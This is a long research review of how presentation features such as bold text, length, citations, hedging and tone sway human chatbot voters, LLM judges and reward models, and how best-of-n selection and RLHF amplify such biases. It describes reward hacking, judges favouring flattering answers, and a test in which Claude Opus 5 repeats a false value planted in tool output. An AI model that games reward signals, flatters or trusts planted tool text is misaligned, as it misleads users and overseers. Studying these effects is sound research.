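People who compare chatbot answers tend to vote for the ones with more bold text. LLM judges respond to presentation too, but not always in the same direction. Several judges from 2026 give lower scores for padding and added citations, both of which raised scores from an older judge. Researchers have found it hard to show that either people or models respond to ease of reading itself, rather than to something else that comes with it.

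### How typography reaches a model

A text-only language model receives tokens, with no typeface, colour or contrast, so Reber and Schwarz's experiment with pale and dark print has no equivalent for it. Chatbots usually format their answers in Markdown, which marks bold text with double asterisks, headings with number signs and bullet points with hyphens. The chat window turns these symbols into formatting for human readers, but an LLM judge receives the symbols themselves. If bold affects the judge's verdict, it is probably because asterisks often appeared in good or popular answers during training.

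Findings differ on how much typeface affects models that read text in images. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that font changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, with handwriting the worst. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), most models lost more accuracy with very small or brush-style type. But *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) found no clear difference between font families, though most models did better with coloured text than with black.

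Text that is easy for people to read may be hard for a model. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026, *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*) placed sharply outlined words over softly shaded ones, and people could read both. At high resolution, most of the models read the outlined words almost as well as people did but almost never read all of the shaded ones. Anyone testing how legibility affects a model would first have to check which text the model can read easily.

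These experiments measured reading rather than belief, and nobody seems to have published a test that varies the typeface or legibility of a claim and asks an image-reading model how true the claim is. The closest is *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026), which gave 13 models passages that contradicted the models' own answers, either as text or as a picture of the same text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 followed the passage more often when it was a picture, while two LLaVA models followed it less often. When a text and a picture supported different answers, swapping their order reversed the overall preference for text or picture in 8 of the 13 models on one dataset and in 6 on the other. The experiment did not vary how clear the print was, so it cannot show whether legibility matters.

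*SynCred-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could detect fabricated images. Their detection rate was 11.1 percentage points lower when the image looked like a screen capture and 9.4 points higher when it looked like a fax. Reducing image quality in general had almost no average effect, which suggests that the models responded to the image's apparent source rather than its clarity.

Page design seems to matter less than the publisher's name. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed models screenshots of news articles and asked whether the source was credible. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judged a source more credible when the page looked like a serious newspaper than when it looked like a tabloid. But with the article and layout unchanged, replacing the name *National Enquirer* with *The New York Times* moved the log-odds of "yes" by about 11, enough to turn a near-certain "no" into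 a near-certain "yes". Across seven models, layout did not outweigh the evidence in the article, whereas the publisher's name could. The question was about the source, so using the name was not in itself a mistake.

### Ease of reading and signs of effort

Only some presentation features make a text easier to read. Legible type helps readers make out the words, and bold, headings and lists help them find the main points. Length, citations, technical terms and a confident tone mostly do not make reading easier, and some make it harder, but they can suggest that the writer worked hard or knows the subject. Flattery, emotional language and emoji have no obvious connection with ease of reading or with the writer's apparent effort or knowledge.

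The division is rough, because a list can look like effort as well as being easy to scan, and a confident sentence is often slightly simpler because it leaves out "possibly" and "might". But the division helps in interpreting the results. Ease of reading could explain why people prefer bold text, but it is unlikely to explain a preference for long answers.

### Votes in a French chatbot arena

Compar:IA is a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 of these votes, covering 116 models.

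Arenas commonly use the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into a rating for each language model. Zilinskas and colleagues used an extension called style control, which Chatbot Arena had applied to its own ranking in 2024. It is a regression that predicts each vote from the two models' identities and from the differences in presentation between their answers:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + Σ γ × Δ)))

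Here β_A and β_B are the two models' ratings. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, in standard deviations, and γ is that feature's weight. The regression finds the ratings and weights that best predict the votes. If answers with more bold win more often than the models' identities would predict, bold gets a positive weight, and models that use a lot of it get lower ratings than they would otherwise.

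The researchers estimated each feature's weight by itself and then together with the other four. For each feature, the table shows how much the odds of winning rise when that feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Estimated by itself | Estimated with the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% |
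| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not significant) |

For two equally rated models, 19% higher odds means winning about 54% of the time instead of 50%.

The ratings before and after this correction have a correlation of 0.985, so the overall order stays much the same. The ratings of 87 models (75%) changed by a statistically significant amount, though with this many votes even a small change can be significant. Some models moved a long way, such as one version of Mistral Large, which fell from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3, which rose from 45th to 27th.

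A larger regression also included length and several measures of language. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, and more varied vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds. Scores on a readability formula designed for French had no significant association with winning. This is some evidence against the idea that voters mainly reward ease of reading, although readability formulas are crude and mostly measure word and sentence length.

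### Why the arena figures are associations

When features occur together, the regression has to divide the credit for a win among them, so the 19% figure does not mean that adding bold to an answer would raise its odds of winning by 19%. On the votes with complete data, the figure for bold fell from 20.4% to 11.0% when the researchers added length and language to the regression.

The regression also does not control for whether an answer was correct. Suppose a model writes three well-organised sections when it knows the subject and one plain sentence when it refuses to answer. Voters who dislike refusals would then seem to like headings. Controlling for each model's identity does not solve this, because the same model wrote both kinds of answer.

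Models that used more formatting also had higher ratings before style control, with a correlation of 0.60. This may be because voters like formatting or because better models use more of it. If style control removed only bias, the corrected ratings should agree more closely with capability tests that do not use votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of this. Among 38 models, the correlation with a broad capability index was 0.717 for the original ranking, 0.703 after correcting for formatting, and 0.635 after also correcting for length and language. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think the corrected ranking measures capability better.

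Bold was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 7.4% higher odds after a longer conversation. People might rely on bold less once they know more about the two models. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways. An arena could test this by randomly assigning voters to see the same answer with or without bold.

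### Length and tone in people's trust

In an experiment, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not improve the answers' accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that the study had 301 participants and that the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, length changed response bias but did not improve sensitivity. Long explanations take more work to read, so people probably took length as a sign of effort or knowledge.

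*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people answered 37.0% of questions correctly by themselves, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 without an explanation, 5.78 with one kind of explanation and 5.70 with another.

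An assertive tone has a less simple effect than length. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. The responses gave either little or a lot of detail, in a hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or very confident ("undoubtedly") tone. Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed people's beliefs the most. Very confident responses also moved ratings towards the AI's position, but fewer people switched sides.

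The detailed responses in Wu and colleagues' experiment contained more facts, statistics and sources, so they differed in evidence as well as presentation. The AI was also right about every factual claim, so the experiment cannot show whether a confident tone makes people accept false claims.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people with a financial incentive at persuading quiz-takers, whether it argued for the right answer or a wrong one. An analysis of the wording suggested that the model's arguments conveyed more conviction, but the researchers did not vary conviction separately, so other differences in the arguments could explain the result.

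### LLM judges and two acceptable answers

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether LLM judges change their verdicts when an answer's presentation changes. They tested padding and emotional tone on mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They tested citations on a wider range of questions for which existing datasets recorded a preferred answer.

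A language model padded the answers with redundant phrases, rewrote them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, or invented a citation for them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised or lowered the share of verdicts favoring the altered answer. The last column gives the range across GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5.

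| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on the worse answer | +13 | +2 | −4 to −1 |
| Padding on the better answer | +9 | −4 | −19 to −10 |
| Citation on the worse answer | +12 | −13 | −36 to −14 |
| Citation on the better answer | +6 | −14 | −39 to −32 |
| Emotional tone on the worse answer | +5 | 0 | −4 to −1 |
| Emotional tone on the better answer | −16 | −61 | −77 to −55 |

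GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and citations, while all five newer judges penalised them. The penalty for padding is easy to miss on the mathematics and science questions, because the newer judges already chose the better answer at least 94% of the time and padding the worse one could hardly make them choose it less. Lukassen and colleagues adapted a benchmark that had padded only the worse answers, which made judges that penalise padding look unbiased.

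Some of these penalties may be reasonable. The better answer's main advantage was its clarity, which padding reduced, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore length. One invented citation has Nelson Mandela discussing the last step in a bird's development, and a judge that notices such a citation has reason to be distrustful. One of the angry answers begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", which a user might well dislike.

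Presentation can also influence a judge without changing its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation. Adding citations or an emotional tone moved a typical model's probability by more than 0.10, without changing its verdict, on about a fifth of the prompts.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that judges differ in how they treat length. Three models, one of them a Llama model, favoured padded answers, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44. Claude slightly favoured shorter answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was about neutral (−0.04). But when the shorter answer was incomplete, every judge, including Claude, chose the longer one at least 88% of the time.

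Some features, such as length, have no correct value, so LLM judges' preferences for them are best compared with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with human majorities on their matched pairs. The judges disagreed with people most about length and vagueness. They also chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Flattery neither makes an answer easier to read nor shows expertise, so this preference is probably closer to sycophancy than to a fluency effect.

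### When the wrong answer is better presented

A judge makes a more serious error when presentation leads it to choose a false answer over a true one. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this error with 500 pairs of answers for each of three features. The wrong answer had fabricated citations and scholarly jargon, a confident tone, or professional formatting such as step headings and equations. The correct answer was plain, except in the tone test, where it was hedged. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

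| Judge | Fake authority | Confident tone | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

Confident tone and formatting rarely led to a wrong choice. Fake authority was a greater problem, and Gemma 4 did no better than chance when faced with it.

Yin and colleagues do not report how often the judges were right on the unaltered answers, so some errors may have causes other than the citations. Many of the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and a judge that shares a misconception could choose the wrong answer even without a citation. This cannot explain all the errors, because the judges made far fewer mistakes in the test of confident tone, which used questions from the same source.

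This seems to conflict with the results of Lukassen and colleagues, whose newer judges penalized answers with citations. The two teams tested different models and added the citations differently. Yin and colleagues worked theirs into the wording, in phrases such as "According to a 2025 study by Dr. Smith at MIT", whereas Lukassen and colleagues put theirs in brackets at the end, where they may have looked out of place. Testing both kinds of citation on the same answers could show whether the citation style explains the conflicting results.

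### Style and relevance in conflicting documents

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) found that style had little influence on how models answered questions from documents. The researchers gave five models a contested question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, with one web paragraph for each side. They paired each paragraph with at least five from the opposing side and tried both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

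Readability did not correlate with win rate in any model, and perplexity had at most a small effect. In every model except GPT-4, the best predictor was how closely the paragraph matched the question.

Wan and colleagues then had a language model rewrite paragraphs to add scientific references or further information, or to sound more objective or technical. Compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, these changes left win rates about the same or lowered them. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised win rates substantially.

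Wan and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore features that people consider important, but they did not test people on the same paragraphs and relied instead on earlier studies of how people judge websites. The rewriting may also have removed or obscured some arguments, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the new references. *MillStone* (2025) objects that the wording of the prompts was not neutral, and cites work by Aggarwal and colleagues in which adding statistics and quotations raised a document's rank in AI-powered search. But statistics can be evidence as well as style, so that result does not directly contradict Wan and colleagues.

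The models that Wan and colleagues tested are now old, and their task was to answer a question. A judge's task is usually to choose the better answer, which makes style more relevant. A finding about one task may not apply to the other, even for the same model.

A newer experiment on Claude Opus 5 also suggests that relevance matters more than format. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked the model for the colour code of an invented item and planted a false code in the prompt. The model gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials when it appeared in a software tool's output, but in none of 22 when it appeared in one of the assistant's own earlier messages. The difference nearly disappeared when Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, one from a tool and one in plain text. The model then gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when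 the tool's record contained it and in all 60 when the plain text did.

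## How reward models learn to reward presentation

Human voters and LLM judges respond to how an answer looks, and developers train reward models on the choices of both. A reward model can therefore learn to score answers higher for their presentation, even if nobody intended it. Developers then use its scores to train other models, so a small bias in the original choices can affect far more answers than the voters and judges compared.

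### How choices become scores

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public dataset used to train many reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, for example as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time.

A reward model that could detect only structure would fit these choices best by scoring structured answers 0.64 points higher. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that lead into a 65.5% chance of being preferred, which matches how often the raters chose structured answers. The average training loss on these pairs would fall from 0.693, its value when the scores are equal, to 0.644. These figures would be the same whatever the raters' reasons for choosing.

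A real reward model detects many features, so it learns to reward structure only to account for choices that the other features fail to predict. Suppose raters always chose the correct answer, which happened to be the structured one in 65.5% of pairs. A reward model that recognised every correct answer would give structure no points, while one that could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones would give it the full 0.64 points. A reward model can therefore learn a presentation bias from raters who have none, and is more likely to if it is poor at spotting errors.

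A few examples can be enough to teach a reward model to prefer formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first removed all comparisons that contained bold text or lists from a training set. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the formatted version in 200 matched pairs. In every row except the first, the list and bold figures come from separate models.

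| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose lists | Chose bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The largest addition was at most about 500 pairs. These pairs were an unusually clear signal to prefer formatting, because the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one was always the preferred answer. Raters' real choices are much noisier, but a typical dataset has tens of thousands of them.

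### How a wrong answer can outscore a right one

Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 point for a correct answer and 0.4 for each presentation feature, such as bold text, a list or a confident tone. A plain correct answer scores 1.0. A wrong answer with all three features scores 1.2, which gives it a 55% chance of being preferred.

With only two features, the wrong answer would score 0.8, and its chance would drop to 45%. Correctness is worth two and a half times as much as any one feature in this example, so the correct answer would always score higher in a test of each feature alone. The error appears only when an answer combines several features, as chatbot answers often do. Real reward models may not add features this neatly, but the example shows how a model can give correctness more weight than any single feature and still rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

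### Five features in matched pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data, on their matched pairs for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of the pairs.

People and the reward models disagreed least about structure. The reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. The models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%.

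Jargon is the most useful of the five for testing whether reward models have learned people's preference for readable text, because it makes most texts harder to read. People chose the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of pairs, but the reward models chose it in 47.5%. The models were nearly indifferent to jargon, whereas they would have avoided it if they had simply copied people's preference. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. At these rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% if their choices were unrelated to people's.

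The training data probably explains this. In that data, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that features of ordinary answers often occur together with other things raters value. An answer full of technical terms may also come from a model that knows the subject. When the matched pairs removed most of these other differences, people preferred plain words.

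The correlation between each feature and being chosen, averaged across the five features, was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's choices on the same kind of pairs. On average, the reward model tended to favor answers with these features, while people slightly disfavored them.

The human figures come from 100 pairs per feature, which gives a margin of error of eight or nine points for length and jargon. Models and people differ by about 26 points on those two features, a gap that chance does not easily explain. The result for vagueness is less certain because the researchers made the human judgments themselves.

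In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in real votes. They collected Chatbot Arena votes for the shorter answer even though it had no more formatting than the other. The rankings of five reward models matched between 20% and 51% of these votes, averaging 33%.

These low figures show that reward models often miss the cases in which a person has a reason to prefer the plainer answer. They do not prove that the reward models were more biased than people. The researchers kept only votes that went against the usual pattern, so a reward model that always predicted the most common human choice would do badly on them.

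### Hedged answers and long answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tone or length could lead five reward models to score a wrong answer above a correct one. Four ranked near the top of a current leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, an early Microsoft language model.

A test of tone used questions with known answers from four benchmarks. Each answer was worded either directly ("The answer is...") or with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the smallest of the newer models.

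A reward model can reasonably score a correct answer slightly lower when it is hedged, since the hedge makes the answer less useful. Scoring it below a direct wrong answer is harder to defend. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest models in the test, scored the hedged correct answer higher than the direct wrong one on only 26.5% of the mathematics questions.

In nearly every test, the reward models scored the direct version of a wrong answer higher than the hedged version, even though a hedge should count in a wrong answer's favour because it at least warns the reader. They also scored direct wording higher when they could not identify the correct answer. Depending on the benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct wording of a correct answer higher on 93% to 100% of the questions where it could identify the correct answer, and on 87% to 100% of those where it could not.

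*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a different response to uncertainty in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. It identified six features in 50 pairs of answers that might raise scores undeservedly, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. A reward model might therefore reward "about 70% likely" and penalise "I'm not sure", but the two papers tested different models, and 50 pairs is a small sample.

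To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length, then with an expanded version of the correct one, nearly three times as long. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher.

| Reward model | Correct solution | Expanded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
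| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing when the solutions were of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long answers rather than skill at mathematics. The four newer models were less likely to choose a correct solution after a small Llama model had expanded it. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Some of this drop may be justified, though, because the Llama model could have introduced mistakes.

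These results are consistent with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models chose longer answers more often than people did, because that study tested an earlier generation of Skywork models on general questions with no correct answer. Together, the two papers suggest that length bias depends heavily on a model's training data and can reverse between generations.

### Common words and familiar styles

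A reward model usually starts as a language model, which has already learned which words are common. Christian and colleagues tested whether this knowledge affects the scores it gives. They gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as a reply. They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

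They then tested whether more common English words received higher scores. Common words tend to be positive, which is a legitimate reason for them to score higher as answers to "best" and "greatest" questions, so the researchers repeated the analysis after adjusting for how positive or negative each word was. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more common words.

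| Question | Before adjusting | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The effect of frequency is clearest for the negative question, where a common positive word is usually a poor answer. For "best", most of the apparent effect disappeared after the adjustment. Published word lists give sentiment values for only some words, so the second analysis probably covered fewer words and was less likely to detect a small effect.

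Christian and colleagues compare the result to the mere exposure effect, which fits because the question calls for an evaluation rather than a truth rating. A preference for common words isn't always a mistake, since many rare tokens are fragments that make no sense as a reply. Frequency is also far from decisive, since one reward model gave some of its highest scores to "sonder", a word coined in 2012.

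The researchers suspect that the reward model gets the preference from the language model it was built on. In support of this, reward models built on the same language model tended to rank the words more similarly, even after the researchers accounted for their leaderboard performance.

Fein and colleagues found a related pattern in whole answers. They measured how predictable 4,800 answers were to each of ten language models relative to the others, which picks out text in a particular model's style. The correlation between this measure and a reward model's scores averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles. Some correlations were positive and others negative, so the reward models seem to favour some styles and penalise others.

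The result is a limited test of the perplexity hypothesis, because the comparison removes the predictability that all language models share. It does count against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which a reward model gives higher scores to text that its own language model rates as more probable, and style affects the scores in no other way.

### A test in which rewording made little difference

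Rewording an answer without changing its meaning can have little effect on a reward model's accuracy. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about subjects such as lifestyle and culture. One answer in each pair covered what the particular user wanted to know, and the other was written to avoid it. They then had a language model rewrite every answer with different vocabulary and sentence structure but the same meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, rising for two and falling for four.

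This is good evidence that these models were not relying on particular words or phrases, but weaker evidence about presentation in general. The same language model rewrote both answers in each pair, so any bias that raised both scores equally would cancel out. The tests that found large biases also added formatting, length or hedging to only one answer, which this test did not do.

Ma and colleagues also trained two simple programs to pick the better answer from style alone, using features such as punctuation and sentence length. These programs were right 61% to 65% of the time, while the reward models averaged only 60% to 68%. The researchers take the programs' scores as a sign that style alone is not enough to solve the task. Style could still account for much of the reward models' success, although the rewriting experiment makes this less likely.

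The reward models did better than guessing even though they had no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to qualities that most people like, including clear structure. Their results are therefore compatible with the preference for structure that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

### How selection and training enlarge the error

A rater who chooses structured answers 65.5% of the time still chooses the plain one in about a third of pairs. But if two answers differ only in structure, a reward model that adds 0.64 points for structure always scores the structured one higher, so any procedure that keeps only the highest-scoring answer will always select it.

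The invented reward model described earlier gives 1.0 point for correctness and 0.4 for each presentation feature. Suppose that 50% of a language model's answers to a question are correct and plain, 45% are wrong and plain, and 5% are wrong but have all three features. The table shows how often best-of-n selection with this reward model would pick a correct answer.

| Answers generated | Chance that the selected answer is correct |
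|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 64 | 4% |

Selection helps at first, because correct answers outscore wrong ones that have none of the three features. But as the number of answers grows, a wrong answer with all three becomes more likely to appear, and it outscores everything else. The collapse depends on no correct answer having these features. If even a few did, they would score 2.2 and eventually be selected.

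*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general condition for this kind of growth: a trait becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the very highest-scoring answers, even if it makes little difference among lower-scoring ones. Best-of-n selection multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to u raised to the power n − 1, where u is the share of answers it outscores. With n = 16, an answer that outscores 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely as before, while one that outscores 80% becomes about half as likely.

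Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that such training aims to produce:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

Here β controls how closely the training keeps the model to its original behaviour, and a smaller β allows larger changes. With the same invented answers and scores, the formula gives 69% accuracy when β is 1, 78% when it is 0.2 and 15% when it is 0.05. Moderate training improves the answers, but strong training mostly teaches the model to produce wrong answers with all three features.

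Real models show a similar rise and fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes work by Gao and others in which the gap between a reward model's scores and true quality grew predictably with the amount of training. Eventually quality fell while the scores kept rising. The survey also cites Singhal and others, who found that answers got steadily longer during training and that optimising for length alone could produce much of the apparent improvement.

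Zhang and colleagues found that best-of-n selection raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. They also had reward models pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, then trained a Llama 3 model to prefer the best answers over the worst. The trained model used more bold text and lists with all four reward models. One of the four had been trained on data without any bold text or lists, so removing formatted answers from the reward model's training data was not enough to prevent the increase.

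Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that the reward model was responsible. They edited a reward model to weaken its response to features such as length and flattery, then trained language models with the original and edited versions. The models trained with the edited version wrote less padded and less flattering answers, at about the same quality, according to Claude Sonnet 5. Because only the reward model changed, other parts of the training cannot explain the difference.

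However, a bias that shows up in matched pairs does not always grow during training. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that often scored a hedged correct answer below a direct wrong one. The small model's answers did not become more confident or less accurate. When the researchers also subtracted points for length, its answers became shorter and more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Perhaps the model had easier ways to raise its score than removing hedges, until the length penalty made some of those ways less rewarding.

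The method of optimisation matters too. Ma and colleagues used the same six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for reinforcement learning with no limit on how far the model could drift from the original. Selection improved average answer quality with all six, but reinforcement learning reduced it below the original model's with two of them. The researchers did not identify the cause, which may have had nothing to do with presentation.

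### Which biases come from people

The preference for structure is the one reward models most clearly learned from human raters. Raters favoured structured answers in the training data, and a different group of people favoured them about as strongly as the reward models did.

Reward models' preference for agreement probably also comes partly from people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis in which human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Fein and colleagues found that when a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right.

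Some reward models learn their preferences from another language model's labels rather than from people's. GPT-4 supplied the labels for two of the four datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. It usually favoured bold text, lists and length more strongly than people did, and it favoured emoji and links, which people did not. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices can learn all of these preferences without any human ratings.

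Raters chose answers with jargon more often, but people disliked jargon when little else differed. The reward models seem to have learned the correlation from the data, even though people didn't prefer the jargon itself. Calling this an inherited human bias would be misleading, because the raters may have been right to choose the answers they did.

Amplification is easiest to recognise where researchers know how strong the original bias was. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding a tiny number of pairs produced a large preference for formatting, and using the reward models to train a language model then made formatting more common. The older Skywork models' preference for length is harder to explain as amplification. Raters in the training data chose the longer answer about as often as the people who judged the matched pairs, who mostly chose the shorter one. There was apparently little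 human preference for length to amplify, so the models' preference may have come from the underlying language models or from some other feature of the data.

The newer models' penalty for long correct answers probably comes from developers' attempts to correct a bias towards long answers, rather than from raters' preferences. The preferences for common words and for certain models' styles may not come from raters either, but this is less certain, because people like familiar things and some raters may have favoured common words or a familiar style.

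The penalty for hedging is the hardest to attribute to either raters or training. Raters may well prefer confident answers, but Fein and colleagues did not show people the pairs they tested on reward models, and earlier experiments on tone gave no simple result. The reward models would have inherited the penalty from people if people ranked a hedged correct answer below a direct wrong one about as often as the models do. If people did so only occasionally, most of the penalty would have arisen in training.

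## What reduces the repetition effect in people, and whether it works on models

One of the most effective ways to reduce the repetition effect in people is to ask them whether a statement is true when they first read it. General warnings are less effective. Developers could try similar methods on a language model by changing its prompt, but researchers have tested few of them on models in a comparable way. Researchers have had more success with retraining a model to ignore repetition and with removing the repeats before the model reads them.

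### Judging accuracy at first reading

In *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020), some participants rated how true each statement was when they first saw it, and others rated how interesting it was. Repetition later raised truth ratings among those who had rated interest, but not among those who had rated truth, as long as they had relevant knowledge. According to the magazine The Psychologist, rating truth first gave no protection against obscure falsehoods, such as "The twenty-first U.S. president was Garfield" (he was the twentieth).

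In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) found the repetition effect even in content moderators, whose job is to review posts that may break a platform's rules. The 199 moderators, mostly from India and the Philippines, rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, did an unrelated task, then rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

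The researchers then tested the accuracy question on the general public in both countries and on 239 moderators. About half the participants rated accuracy when they first read the headlines, and the rest rated interest. The table shows how much repetition changed later accuracy ratings of false headlines, in scale points.

| Sample | After rating interest | After rating accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| India (997 people) | +0.11 | −0.03 |
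| Philippines (1,184 people) | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| Moderators (239 people) | +0.09 | about −0.06 |

The accuracy question removed the repetition effect in all three samples. But participants gave both sets of ratings in one sitting, so the experiments do not show how long the protection lasts.

*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) used claims about products from invented brands, so nobody could check them against memory. In one experiment, 527 people read 60 of these claims, did sums for about a minute, and then rated the claims truer than new ones. In another, 519 people rated the truth of the claims at first reading, and repetition had no significant effect on their later ratings.

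This conflicts with the finding that an accuracy question helps only people with relevant knowledge. Bell and colleagues compared two separate experiments, which is weaker evidence than randomly assigning people to tasks. But Ye and colleagues also found an average effect close to zero after a truth rating, in a meta-analysis that includes many studies of obscure trivia. Knowledge probably makes the remedy more reliable without always being necessary.

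Deciding whether to share a headline may also make people think about whether it is true. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* compares two earlier studies of news headlines. Repetition had a larger effect when people had first rated how funny the headlines were than when they had first rated how willing they were to share them.

In the closest test on a model, by Griffin and colleagues, repetition had no effect on statements that GPT-3 had already rated for truth. Nobody seems to have tried this with search results, by having a model rate each document's claims as it reads them and then answer the user's question.

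### Why the timing matters

People who judge a statement when they first read it may store their verdict with it, which Bell and colleagues call a "true" or "false" tag. If they can recall the tag when they see the statement again, they have a better basis for judging it than ease of processing.

Two of their results fit this account. Claims labelled as advertising got slightly lower ratings both at first reading and at the test. It made no difference whether 20% or 60% of the claims were advertising, so participants did not seem to be learning a general rule about how far to trust repeated claims.

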